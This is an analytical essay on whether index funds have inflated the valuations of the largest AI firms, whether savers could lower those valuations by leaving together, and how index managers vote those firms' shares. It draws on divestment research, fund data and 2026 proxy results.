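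Tsekova and Hajric (2025), in *Quant who said passive era is 'worse than Marxism' doubles down*, present the note as arguing that index flows have amplified the dominance of the largest technology companies. The note's claim is more qualified. One character, Salviati, refuses to say that indexing caused the concentration, noting that technology rewards scale and that concentration has peaked before. Another, Pangloss, asks for evidence that capital is going to the wrong places.

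The charge is weaker because active investors still set the prices at which companies raise money, and because challengers can still raise it. Tsekova and Hajric report that Goldman Sachs found company fundamentals to be the main driver of valuations, and that Citigroup found active managers to have far more influence than passive ones on how a stock performs relative to its industry. Anthropic, a challenger, received about $91.6 billion from its listing before any Nasdaq-100 fund had to buy a share.

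Second, managers allocate most corporate capital. When Meta spends its advertising profits on a data centre, its executives make that decision and don't need money from any fund. An index fund's failure to judge the project therefore matters less than it would if companies had to ask shareholders for every dollar. This also means the giants' main financial advantage over smaller rivals is their profits, which they would have with or without index funds.

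A narrower complaint still holds. If index money raises the largest companies' prices more than others', it gives them slightly cheaper capital for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Fraser Jenkins's employer sells active funds, so it has an interest in the argument, but Jiang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their model. They suggest that falling financing costs at the largest firms may have contributed to the rise of dominant companies across the economy.

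### Whether highly valued firms invest more

Cheaper capital changes the economy only if companies invest it. A manager who believes the company's shares are overpriced can issue new ones and hold the cash or repay debt, without building anything.

Studies have repeatedly found that companies issue more shares when prices are high. Sammon and Shim cite work by Frazzini and Lamont showing that companies held by funds with large inflows tend to issue shares. The link between share prices and investment is strongest for companies that need outside money. In *When Does the Market Matter?* (2003), Baker, Stein and Wurgler ranked US companies by how much they depended on selling shares. Investment by the most dependent fifth was almost three times as sensitive to share prices as investment by the least dependent fifth. Young AI companies that lose money would rank near the top of such a list, while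 Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, with their large profits and little debt, would have ranked near the bottom for most of the past decade.

Jiang and colleagues cite two studies of how index ownership affects companies' investment. Gutiérrez and Philippon found that companies with more passive owners invest less, and attributed this to weaker oversight from shareholders, not to share prices. Antoniou and colleagues found that ETFs tie companies' investment decisions more closely to share prices. Both findings could be true, since a company might invest less on average and still adjust its investment more when its share price moves.

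Jiang and colleagues add that indexing may have held back investment across the economy, because the largest overvalued companies get the biggest fall in financing costs but may not have the best projects. Large companies don't seem to be underinvesting in the AI build-out, but their money could still be going to the wrong projects if the data centres earn less than smaller companies would have earned with the same capital.

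## Whether savers could withdraw their money together

Savers who dislike what the largest AI firms do could sell their index funds or switch to funds that hold less of those firms. One saver's exit has no visible effect, but if investors who own a tenth of the market left together, the largest AI firms' share prices might fall by roughly 5% to 11%. The firms' cost of equity would probably rise by less than a quarter of a percentage point. No withdrawal on that scale was under way in 2026, and automatic enrolment in pension plans makes one less likely.

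### The collective-action argument

The case that savers cannot stop the process by leaving has five steps:

1. One saver's sale is too small to affect a firm's share price or its conduct.
2. Leaving costs that saver something in fees, tax or diversification.
3. Other investors may buy whatever savers sell.
4. Each saver therefore does better by staying, whatever the others do.
5. So everyone stays, even if they would all prefer the result of leaving together.

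The claim that a single saver's holding is very small is well supported. In May 2026, a saver with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund owned about $720 of Alphabet, a company worth more than $4 trillion. Selling that holding would put less than one five-billionth of the company on the market.

The cost of leaving varies more than the argument implies. In a taxable US account, a saver who sells $10,000 of fund shares with a $4,000 gain owes $600 at a 15% tax rate. Savers owe no tax when they switch funds inside a retirement plan, and they can send new contributions elsewhere without selling anything. Some alternative funds charge no more than an ordinary index fund.

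The larger cost is potentially missing gains. According to Fintool's *Goldman Sachs Launches AI-Free Index as Tech Concentration Hits Record High* (2026), the S&P 500 rose 76% in the three years to February 2026, while a version without AI stocks rose 32%. Over the next three years, the version without AI stocks could just as well do better.

Every sale needs a buyer, so the third step is true of any exit. If others bought at an unchanged price, leaving together would achieve nothing. The argument therefore holds only if a joint exit would lower prices, and falling prices change what each saver has reason to do.

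### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by making one choice whatever the others do, but if everyone makes it, they all end up worse off than if they had all chosen differently. Whether savers face a prisoner's dilemma depends on what they want and how far prices would fall.

Suppose a saver has $10,000 in an index fund, including $4,000 in the largest AI firms, and leaving the fund costs $100. If the other savers leave, AI shares fall by either 2% or 10%. A saver who leaves with them sells halfway through the fall and so bears half the loss. The table compares an objector, who values the effect of a joint exit at $500, with a saver who wants only the returns.

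| | Others stay | Others leave, AI shares fall 2% | Others leave, AI shares fall 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objector stays | $0 | +$420 | +$100 |
| Objector leaves | −$100 | +$360 | +$200 |
| Returns-only saver stays | $0 | −$80 | −$400 |
| Returns-only saver leaves | −$100 | −$140 | −$300 |

If prices would fall by only 2%, objectors face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by staying, whatever the others do, but they would all gain $360 by leaving together and gain nothing if they all stay. A promise to leave doesn't help, because each would profit by breaking it.

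With a 10% fall, an objector who expects the others to leave should leave too. This is a coordination problem, which is easier to solve because savers only need a good reason to believe that others will act. In this example, the problem becomes one of coordination when the fall exceeds 5%, the point at which the extra loss from staying equals the $100 cost of leaving.

When the fall is small, savers who want only the returns stay invested, which is also the outcome they like best. When it is large, they could end up in a run, each selling because the others are selling, although all of them would have been better off if nobody had sold.

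The example probably exaggerates the danger of a run. If prices fall because of selling, and not because profits have worsened, savers who stay invested can reinvest at lower prices and earn higher returns later. A worker 30 years from retirement has little reason to fear that kind of fall. Objectors with long horizons therefore still face a prisoner's dilemma, because each has a reason to stay invested even if the others sell.

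*Divestment may burst the carbon bubble* (2019) models a cascade of this kind in fossil fuel shares, which collapse once enough investors expect strict climate policy. The model assumes that all investors are equally wealthy and leaves out fossil fuel reserves that governments or private owners hold. It shows how such a collapse could unfold but does not estimate how likely one is.

Savers' behaviour does not reveal how many of them are objectors, because objectors and other savers both stay when they expect others to stay. The reasons people give for leaving are slightly better evidence. For *Equal-weight S&P 500 fund breaks $100 billion mark as advisors diversify*, Greenberg (2026) interviewed three investment advisers about clients who were worried about the AI trade or didn't realise how much of it they owned. All three discussed risk and return, and none mentioned clients who objected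 to AI companies' conduct. Three advisers are a tiny sample, but their accounts fit the view that most savers mainly want the returns, in which case the collective-action argument does not apply to them.

### What divestment research says about scale

Most research on mass selling concerns polluters and other companies that some investors avoid on ethical grounds. In *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001) asked how many investors must refuse to hold polluters' shares before any polluter reforms. In their model, the remaining investors must hold all the polluters' shares. Because they bear more of the risk, they pay less for the shares, which raises the polluters' cost of capital. A polluter reforms if the gain from winning back the green investors exceeds the cost of cleaning up.

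*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* finds that, with realistic inputs, green investors must make up more than 20% of the market before any polluter reforms. At the time, they controlled at most 10% of invested funds. Index funds held 19% of the US stock market at the end of 2025, so even if every saver in those funds refused to hold AI firms, they would fall just short of 20%.

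The threshold depends on what reform costs, so it would differ for AI firms. Suppose a company worth $4 trillion would regain 10% of its value by meeting savers' demands. It would accept changes that cost its shareholders up to $400 billion. If savers demanded that it give up a business its managers expected to earn trillions, a 20% boycott would not be enough.

Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) found that existing funds that select companies on social grounds hold companies with less pollution and safer workplaces, but do not significantly change how companies behave. They got the same result when they used an outside shock to the amount of money in such funds, which helps to separate the funds' influence from their choice of companies.

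### Berk and van Binsbergen's formula

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, argue that selling shares is a poor way to change a company. It hands the seller's votes to someone who probably cares less about the issue, so any effect must come through the cost of capital. They estimate that effect with a simple formula:

rise in cost of capital ≈ market premium × V × (g ÷ (1 − g)) × (1 − ρ²)

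The market premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets. V is the shunned companies' part of the stock market, and g is the fraction of wealth that belongs to investors who refuse to hold those companies' shares. The correlation between the returns of the shunned shares and those of all other shares is ρ. It is 1 if the two groups always move together and 0 if their movements are unrelated.

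The term g ÷ (1 − g) measures how much more of the shunned shares the remaining investors must hold. If 2% of investors leave, the other 98% must each hold about 2% more, and if half leave, the rest must each hold twice as much. The last term is the part of the shunned shares' risk that the other shares don't already carry. When the two groups of shares are close substitutes, investors need almost no inducement to swap one for the other.

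Berk and van Binsbergen took the shunned companies to be those in a broad US index that did not qualify for its socially responsible version, FTSE4Good. These made up 27% of the market, and their correlation with the rest was 0.93. With a premium of 6% and 2% of investors abstaining:

6% × 27% × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0044%

That is 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A company that had to earn 8% on a new project would now have to earn 8.0044%. Industry groups claim that as many as 33% of investors follow social criteria, which would raise the result to 10.6 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that abstainers would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. At 80%, the formula gives about 88 basis points.

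A study of companies joining or leaving the FTSE4Good index found that joining raised a company's share price by only 0.24%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### The formula applied to the largest AI firms

Two of these inputs look different for the largest AI firms. These firms make up more of the market, with the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 at about 40% of the index in 2026. They are also harder to replace in a portfolio. An investor who sells an oil company can buy other shares that respond to the economy in much the same way, but no other group of US companies resembles Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet in both size and business.

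The correlation is the harder input to estimate because it changes quickly. Rallies' *Magnificent Seven Correlation with S&P 500 Turns Negative, Valuations Under 25x* reports that the seven companies' correlation with the equal-weight S&P 500 fell below zero in February 2026, after three years in which the two moved closely together. The average correlation between pairs of the seven companies also fell, from 0.78 in mid-2025 to 0.27 in July 2026, according to State Street's *Mind on the Market* (2026). But AI shares and the rest of the market fell together during the sell-off of November 2026.

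Those readings cover short periods, while the formula needs the correlation investors expect over years. The table therefore uses Berk and van Binsbergen's 0.93, the 0.8 they found with a narrower definition of shunned companies, and a deliberately low 0.5. It sets V at 40% and keeps the 6% premium.

| Investors who leave | Correlation 0.93 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7 basis points | 1.8 | 3.7 |
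| 10% | 3.6 | 9.6 | 20 |
| 20% | 8.1 | 22 | 45 |
| 50% | 32 | 86 | 180 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the effect for the AI giants is about four times Berk and van Binsbergen's original estimate. Half of the market, instead of four-fifths, would be enough to raise the cost of capital by almost 90 basis points. The formula also assumes that the shunned shares are as volatile as the market. If AI shares are 1.3 times as volatile, every figure in the table rises by a factor of 1.3², or about 1.7.

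These changes in the cost of capital are still small. If a tenth of investors left, a firm that needed an 8% return on a new data centre would need about 8.1%.

A small change in the cost of capital can still cause a large change in the share price. For a company with a dividend yield of 1% and steady growth, a rise of 9.6 basis points in the cost of capital would push the yield to 1.096%, which means a fall of about 9% in the share price. If the company pays out 2% of its value a year, including buybacks, the fall is about 5%. The lower price would affect savers more than the company, unless the company was about to sell shares.

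### Van der Beck's larger estimates

The formula assumes that investors readily swap one group of shares for another whenever prices make it worthwhile. Van der Beck (2022) tested this assumption in *Flow-Driven ESG Returns*, using the trades of large institutions. The paper combined the holdings of 551 funds that choose companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria into one portfolio, then estimated how much prices had to move before other institutions would sell to these funds.

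Buying 1% of the shares of a company that these funds favoured raised its price by 1.11%. Each dollar that moved from the whole market into the ESG portfolio added $0.40 to the total value of the favoured companies. In a later version of the research (van der Beck, 2023), the figure is $0.70 for each dollar flowing towards such companies. The estimates depend on the method, but both are far from zero.

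In Berk and van Binsbergen's main case, investors with 2% of the market's wealth sell all their shares in the companies they shun, which raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points. At a dividend yield of 2%, that would lower those companies' share prices by about 0.2%. Van der Beck's estimate would imply a fall of about 2.2%, ten times as much.

Van der Beck also re-examined the index that Berk and van Binsbergen had used. Funds that track it did not buy every company that joined. When they traded a company's shares heavily, the price rose significantly, by between 0.87% and 1.69% for each 1% of the shares they bought. This is a good explanation for the small average effect, since an index change that nobody trades on should not move a price.

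The two approaches differ less for the AI giants. If investors with a tenth of the market sold all their shares in those firms, prices would fall by about 11% according to van der Beck's figure, and by 5% to 9% according to the formula with a correlation of 0.8. Van der Beck's figure comes from ordinary-sized trades in single companies, so it may understate the effect of selling several giants at once. It could also overstate the lasting effect if more investors bought the shares over time.

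Both approaches also imply that the cost of equity rises modestly. An 11% price fall raises a 1% dividend yield to 1.12% and a 2% payout yield to 2.25%. Berk and van Binsbergen's conclusion that selling barely affects companies can therefore hold even if their estimate of the price effect is too low.

### The same elasticity for buying and selling

Critics of indexing sometimes argue both that index money has pushed up the share prices of giant firms and that savers could not lower those prices by withdrawing their money. The first claim requires other investors to respond weakly to prices (inelastic demand), while the second requires them to buy as soon as prices dip (elastic demand). The table shows the effect of savers buying or selling 5% of a giant firm's shares at three levels of price response.

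| Price response to trading 1% of the shares | Savers buy 5% | Savers sell 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (implied by Berk and van Binsbergen's main case) | +0.5% | −0.5% |
| 1.1% (van der Beck) | +5.5% | −5.5% |
| 2% (Chaudhry's typical figure) | +10% | −10% |

If the bottom row is right, index money affects prices and a mass exit would do harm, including to the savers who were slow to leave. If the top row is right, an exit would achieve little, but index money would also have done little to raise prices. It is inconsistent to combine the gain from the bottom row with the loss from the top one.

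A joint exit might lower prices somewhat less than the original inflow raised them. When savers leave, active investors have to buy the giants' shares. In the earlier example from Jiang and colleagues' model, their buying lowered a giant's value by only about three-fifths as much as their selling the same number of shares raised it. Buying cheap shares is also less risky than shorting expensive ones. But nothing in this work supports a twentyfold difference like the one between the top and bottom rows.

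Savings enter index funds over decades, which gives other investors and the companies themselves time to supply shares. If savers withdrew suddenly, those investors and companies would have much less time to find the money to buy shares. However, they would be more willing to buy after prices fell if they expected savers to return within months.

The effect of withdrawals also depends on where the money goes. Savers who switch to another share fund move money from the largest companies to smaller ones, so the market as a whole need not fall. Savers who switch to bonds or cash take money out of shares. Gabaix and Koijen's estimate implies that each dollar withdrawn this way would reduce the value of the whole market by about $5, and shares in companies with no connection to AI would fall too.

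A critic can consistently argue that leaving index funds is futile if they drop the claim that index money inflated the value of the largest AI firms. On that view, AI firms grew because of their profits, and savers can do little about it by selling. This fits the evidence on how the firms pay for their data centres, but it gives savers no particular reason to blame index funds.

### Equal-weight funds as an exit

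Savers who want to hold less of the largest AI firms can choose from many funds. The most popular is the $100 billion Invesco S&P 500 Equal Weight ETF. Estrada (2026), in *Why 'equal weight' S&P 500 funds are having a moment*, reports that it returned 15.95% from the start of 2026 to 26 August, compared with 12.37% for a cap-weighted S&P 500 fund. The equal-weight index had about 17% in technology, while the standard index had 38%.

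Equal weighting did well for eight months, but David Ellis, one of the advisers Greenberg interviewed, pointed out that it had trailed cap weighting for most of the previous decade. He said he would want more evidence before changing a portfolio's structure.

An equal-weight fund is also limited in how much money it can take in. Brendan McCann of Morningstar told Estrada that the fund would find it harder to rebalance if its assets quadrupled, because it has to trade the smallest companies in the index in the same dollar amounts as the largest. With $100 billion, it puts about $200 million into each company, which is 2% of a company worth $10 billion. With $400 billion, it would need to own 8% of that company.

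Index funds that invest in US shares hold about $15 trillion. If a tenth of that moved to equal weighting across 500 companies, the funds would need $3 billion of each company's shares, which is 30% of a company worth $10 billion. Small companies' share prices would rise sharply long before the funds held that much. Savers as a group therefore cannot use equal weighting to leave the largest companies. It works only for a minority, because somebody has to own those companies.

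### Funds that cap or exclude AI firms

Capped funds limit the largest holdings and otherwise follow market value, so they could absorb more money. iShares, BlackRock's fund brand, offers a US fund that caps each S&P 500 company at 3% at each rebalancing. Its ten largest companies can therefore make up no more than 30% of the fund at that point, compared with about 40% of the ordinary index. The fund returned 7.48% from the start of 2026 to 25 November, just after the worst of that month's sell-off.

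Other funds exclude some companies entirely. ProShares runs one without the technology sector. The Defiance Large Cap ex-Mag 7 ETF (XMAG) holds the S&P 500 without the Magnificent Seven (Beren, 2026, *XMAG vs. MAGS*). Pensions & Investments' *XOEF* describes a fund that excludes the 100 largest companies.

| Fund | Yearly fee | Assets (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| iShares 3% capped, US | 0.09% after a discount | $32 million (December) |
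| iShares 3% capped, Europe | 0.20% | $290 million (August) |
| ProShares S&P 500 without technology | 0.09% after a discount | $374 million (November) |
| iShares S&P 500 without the 100 largest | 0.20% | $22 million (July) |

According to BlackRock, the European version of the capped fund is about nine times the size of the American one. The four funds together hold about $720 million, or less than $1 for every $20,000 in US share index funds. Two of them charge less than the 0.14% that the average index ETF charged in 2025, so high fees cannot be the main reason so few savers use them.

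Savers who switch to a fund labelled as excluding technology in order to avoid AI can be misled. The fund still holds Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which belong to other sectors, and holds them at higher weights than the full index does. If technology is 35% of the index and Alphabet is 7.2%, Alphabet would be about 11% of the fund, so these savers would own more of a leading AI developer than before.

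XMAG has a similar problem. Briefly's *The S&P 500 Without Big Tech Is Quietly Beating the Full Index* reports that the fund charges 0.35% and that technology is still its largest sector, at 21%. The fund's top holding is Broadcom, which sells AI chips.

Even a fund designed around physical businesses remains partly exposed to AI spending. Roundhill launched one in May 2026 that charges 0.35% a year and holds 100 companies with "heavy assets and low obsolescence", such as engine makers and truck fleets. The fund's top holding is Cummins, according to *The Anti-AI ETF Is Here* (Ehsan, 2026). Cummins had record sales in its power business that summer, partly because data centres were buying its backup generators.

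Goldman Sachs has created a version of the S&P 500 without AI stocks. Axios' *Goldman Sachs launches AI-free index* (2026) reports that only the bank's clients have access, so ordinary savers can't use it.

Avoiding particular companies is simpler than avoiding AI. *New 'Ex-Elon' ETFs exclude Tesla and SpaceX from indexes* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX's fast entry into the Nasdaq-100 prompted a small New York firm, Subversive ETFs, to file to launch versions of the Nasdaq-100 and the S&P 500 without any company that Elon Musk founded, controls or leads. The firm planned to launch the funds in September and to charge more than an ordinary index fund does. Fund companies can quickly offer investors a way to avoid particular stocks when they expect demand for it.

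### Default enrolment in pension plans

Many savers never chose an index fund. In a 401(k), a US workplace retirement plan, an employer can enrol new staff automatically and invest part of each pay cheque in a default fund unless they object. The default is usually a target-date fund, which holds mostly shares for young workers and moves towards bonds as they near retirement. Estrada notes that most target-date funds track the cap-weighted index for their US shares.

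Defaults strongly affect what people do. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company that began enrolling new employees in its savings plan automatically. The default was to save 3% of pay in a money market fund, a very safe investment with low returns. Participation rose sharply, and a substantial fraction of the new participants kept both the default rate and the default fund. Few employees hired earlier, who had to choose for themselves, had picked that combination.

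The earlier employees' choices show that most people at the company did not want the default fund. Many new employees stayed in it anyway, although they could easily have switched. Cautious savers in a money market fund in the 1990s may differ from workers in a target-date fund in 2026, but the target-date fund has earned high returns, which gives those workers less reason to leave. Those returns and the new employees' inertia both suggest that few will.

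This inertia keeps money flowing to the largest firms whatever savers think of them. It also makes a run less likely, because people who never look at their fund don't sell when others do. Savers who do want to leave can normally choose only from their employer's list of funds, which may not include one without AI firms.

The same inertia gives great power to whoever picks the default. If an employer's plan has 50,000 workers with $100,000 each, and 1% of them switch funds on their own, they move $50 million. The committee that runs the plan can move most of the $5 billion total with one decision, by changing the default and transferring existing balances. A joint exit would require agreement among the committees of large employers and public pension funds instead of millions of savers.

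Those committees have strong reasons to stay, too. US law requires them to act prudently and in savers' financial interest, so they would struggle to justify an exit by saying that savers dislike AI firms. They also risk blame for poor returns. If an employer had moved its workers' US shares into the AI-free version of the S&P 500 in early 2023, three years later it would have had to explain why those shares had gained 32% instead of 76%.

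## Who votes the shares that index funds hold

A saver in an index fund owns a small part of each AI firm, but the fund's manager normally casts the votes. The manager cannot sell a firm it disapproves of while the firm stays in the index, so it influences the firm mainly through voting and private talks. In 2026 the three largest index managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, held about a fifth of Nvidia's shares. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders could outvote all other shareholders combined.

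### What the three managers own

Shareholders elect directors, cast advisory votes on executives' pay, and vote on proposals from other shareholders. Most of those proposals are requests, which the board can decline even if they pass.

Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together hold roughly 20% of the US stock market, according to Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*. Investing.com's page *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* lists Vanguard with 9.33% of Nvidia, BlackRock with 7.98% and State Street with 4.08%, or 21.4% in all. The three probably have similar stakes in Microsoft and other widely held companies, since index funds own the same fraction of each firm's float.

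A manager does not vote every share it holds. BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* reports that clients with just over three-quarters of the firm's public equity assets leave their votes to its main stewardship team. At Nvidia, that would give the team about 6% of the votes. Other BlackRock teams and clients control the votes on the rest of BlackRock's shares. Vanguard splits its voting between two teams, according to its *Illustrative beneficial ownership information*.

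The managers have much less power where founders hold special shares. The founders' figures below come from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

| Company | Founders' part of the votes | Three managers' part of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | No high-vote shares | 21% |
| Alphabet | 52.9% | 7–9% (estimate) |
| Meta | 60.8% | 6–8% (estimate) |

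The upper estimates assume that the three own the same fraction of the ordinary voting shares as they do at Nvidia. The lower estimates scale that fraction down to match BlackRock's disclosed 2.5% of Alphabet's votes.

### Coates's problem of twelve

In *The Future of Corporate Governance Part I*, the Harvard law professor John Coates argues that indexing will concentrate control of companies. He defines the "problem of twelve" as the likelihood that roughly twelve people will soon have practical power over most US public companies. His argument relies on data showing that more money follows indices than most observers realise.

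A manager can have this power with less than half the votes. Coates argues that index funds increasingly hold the "median vote", the one that decides a contest when other investors disagree. Suppose the three managers vote their 21.4% of Nvidia together and every other shareholder votes too. A proposal then needs about 36% of the other votes to pass if the three support it, and about 64% if they oppose it. They therefore decide the outcome whenever support among other shareholders falls between those figures.

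Coates's best-known example is the oil company ExxonMobil, where a small activist fund won board seats in 2021 with index managers' support. In Harvard Law School's *Outsized control and outsized risk*, Coates judges that the board change almost certainly would not have happened without that support.

RealClearMarkets' *The Problem of Three In the Voting of Public Company Shares* (2021) replies that the problem already exists, with three managers instead of twelve people. It objects that these managers control over 20% of the votes in S&P 500 companies without having an economic interest in the shares. This is overstated, since managers have a weak interest through fees that rise with the value of their funds.

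### Bebchuk and Hirst's opposite worry

Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) argue in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* that index fund managers have strong incentives to spend too little on overseeing companies and to defer too much to the companies' managers. They examined the oversight that index fund managers do and do not carry out and found it broadly consistent with those incentives.

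Index fund managers have little financial incentive to influence the firms they hold. In a hypothetical example, a manager holds $10 billion of a firm's shares and spends $2 million persuading the board to drop a bad plan. The shares rise by 0.5%, so the fund's savers gain $50 million. At a fee of 0.14%, the manager earns an extra $70,000 a year and needs almost 29 years to recover the $2 million. Rival index funds that own the same firm get the same 0.5% rise without spending anything. The manager may also want to run the firm's pension plan, which gives it another reason to avoid opposing the board.

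Coates and Bebchuk and Hirst can both be right, because Coates describes power that fund managers could use, while Bebchuk and Hirst explain why managers seldom use it. Recent voting records fit Bebchuk and Hirst's account better.

### How the managers vote

Stewart (2026), in *US Proxy-Voting Trends*, studied votes at more than 500 large and mid-sized US companies for the research firm Morningstar. The three managers backed 98.7% of management's resolutions in 2025, up from 96.0% in 2023. They backed 7.5% of shareholders' resolutions, compared with 28.8% for the 40 US managers outside the ten largest.

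The three also rarely vote to replace directors. In 2025, Vanguard supported 8.6% of the candidates that activist investors ran against a company's own nominees, State Street supported 11% and BlackRock supported 14%, according to Semafor.

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street do not vote identically in ordinary elections, however. *Divergent Mandates* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that State Street supported 89.2% of directors in its 2025 sample, while Vanguard voted against fewer than 5%. BlackRock voted with management on about 88% of proposals worldwide in the year to June 2026. This is lower than Stewart's average partly because it includes many Asian and European companies, where BlackRock objects more often.

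Some critics want to stop the three managers from voting, expecting that this would reduce activism. Stewart's research suggests the opposite, according to Net Zero Investor's *Top US managers dampen market support for shareholder resolutions*. Average support for shareholder resolutions was 19.7% in 2025. If the three managers cast a quarter of the votes and backed 7.5% of the resolutions, average support among everyone else was about 24%. Removing their votes would therefore have raised support by around four percentage points, too little for most proposals to pass.

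### A majority that loses at Alphabet

Alphabet's Class A shares have one vote each, its Class C shares have none, and its Class B shares, which insiders hold, have ten. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, shows that Class B made up 6.9% of the shares and 58.9% of the votes.

In June 2026, Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal to give every share one vote. Alphabet does not publish results by class, so the middle column is calculated as if every Class B share voted against the proposal. The last column excludes only the votes of the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and is calculated as if both opposed it.

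| | All votes | Without Class B | Without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for (million) | 3,847 | 3,847 | 3,847 |
| Votes cast (million) | 12,370 | 4,013 | 4,897 |
| Support | 31.1% | 95.9% | 78.6% |

On either assumption, a large majority of outside votes favoured the proposal, but it still lost. Higher turnout among outside shareholders could not have changed the result, because all the Class A shares together carry only 41.1% of the votes. BlackRock almost certainly supported the proposal, because it had around 350 million votes and, if all the Class B shares opposed the proposal, only about 145 million other votes did.

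The same analysis estimates that only 40.7% of votes outside Class B approved executives' pay. This result is less certain, because support is about 51% when only the founders' votes are removed. Whether most outsiders objected depends on how the other Class B holders voted.

Meta's shareholders also voted in 2026 on a proposal to give each share one vote. It received 26.5% of the vote, though Glass Lewis calculates that most outside shareholders supported it. Elon Musk's SpaceX also has high-vote shares, so the Nasdaq-100 funds that had to buy its stock in July 2026 gained little say over the company.

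Anthropic limits shareholders' power in another way, through a Long-Term Benefit Trust it announced in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. A large enough supermajority of ordinary shareholders could change the arrangement, but index funds will at first hold far less than that. Nasdaq-100 funds were expected to need 110 to 150 million shares, about 1% of the company.

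### Votes on AI

Shareholders have begun to question companies about AI at annual meetings. Glass Lewis counted at least ten AI-related proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2026, more than in any earlier year. Average support fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

| Company | Request in 2026 | Support | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Report on data centres and climate targets | 18.4% | Not applicable |
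| Alphabet | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Meta | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | Not available |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee oversee AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Amazon | Set up a workers' advisory council on AI | 0.001% | Not applicable |

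A proposal at IBM received 2.4% support, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026). Boardroom Alpha's *NVDA 2026 annual meeting* (2026) lists four shareholder proposals on Nvidia's ballot, none about AI.

Founders' votes explain some of the low totals at Alphabet and Meta, but not those at IBM or Amazon. Most of the proposals asked for reports. The two that asked to change who oversees AI got especially little support. Glass Lewis attributes this to investors' reluctance to override a board without a clear problem and a sensible remedy. None of the proposals in the table would have limited which decisions a company hands to AI.

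BlackRock supported one of the 318 environmental and social proposals it voted on worldwide in the year to June 2026, so it backed at most one of the AI proposals in that category. When it opposed a proposal, it usually said that the company already managed the risk, or that the request was too prescriptive or lacked economic merit. Vanguard and State Street probably opposed most of the AI proposals too, since the three managers supported an average of 7.5% of shareholder resolutions in 2025.

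Their votes could change how much support a proposal appears to have among outside shareholders. By the estimates above, the three hold 950 million to 1,250 million of Alphabet's Class A votes. Assuming all three opposed the data proposal, their backing would have raised support outside Class B from 38% to between 61% and 69%. The proposal would still have been heavily defeated, with about 20% to 22% support in the official result.

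Companies sometimes act before a vote. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on its audit committee. The timing doesn't prove that shareholder pressure caused the change.

### Letting savers choose a voting policy

Index managers have responded to criticism of their power by letting some investors choose how the fund votes their portion of its shares. These investors pick a general policy from a menu instead of voting on each proposal. One policy might follow the board's advice, for example, while another gives more weight to environmental and social issues.

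| | Vanguard Investor Choice | BlackRock Voting Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible assets, mid-2026 | About $4 trillion | $3.96 trillion |
| Assets taking part | $151 billion | $923 billion |
| Take-up by assets | 4% | 23% |

Vanguard (2026) reports that participation rose from 82,000 investors in 2025 to 507,000 in 2026. That is only about 2% of the 22 million who were eligible early in the year. Employers account for some of the growth in assets. Nearly 80 retirement plan sponsors, representing more than a million workers, took part. In those plans, the employer may choose the voting policy for workers who have expressed no view.

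Some savers who choose a voting policy are no more critical of management than Vanguard is. By assets, 38% chose to follow company boards, 28% chose the fund's own policy and 22% chose one focused on wealth. Only 12% chose the environmental and social policy, which amounts to about $18 billion, or less than half of 1% of the eligible money. Support was higher among participants under 30, 38% of whom chose that policy.

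Vanguard plans to extend the programme to all its US share index funds in 2027. Wider voting choice would address part of Coates's objection by dispersing the managers' power. It could also weaken oversight, since a manager with 9% of the votes can get a meeting with a board more easily than thousands of savers with a tiny fraction each.

### Pressure from Washington and the states

In 2025 and 2026, US authorities made it harder for index managers to challenge companies. In February 2025, SEC staff warned large investors that they could lose the right to report their holdings on a simpler form if they pressed management too hard, for example by making their votes for directors depend on whether the company adopted a particular policy. BlackRock says such rules also limit its ability to propose resolutions or nominate directors, and it does neither.

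Texas and ten other states also sued all three managers in November 2024, accusing them of using their stakes in coal companies to reduce output. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in August 2025. A December 2025 executive order aimed mainly at proxy advisers such as Glass Lewis also asked the SEC to consider curbing environmental and social shareholder proposals, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*.

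Weil's *Updated for 2026 Proxy Season* shows that all three managers removed references to board diversity from their policies for 2026 and now expect companies to disclose less about sustainability. Their support for shareholder proposals was already low before most of these measures, so political pressure cannot be the only cause.

The SEC also moved to end shareholders' federal right to put proposals on a company's ballot. In November 2025 its staff stopped answering most companies' requests to exclude proposals, and in August 2026 they withdrew from the process completely, according to *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and Pustulka, 2026). In September the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposed to leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own rules.

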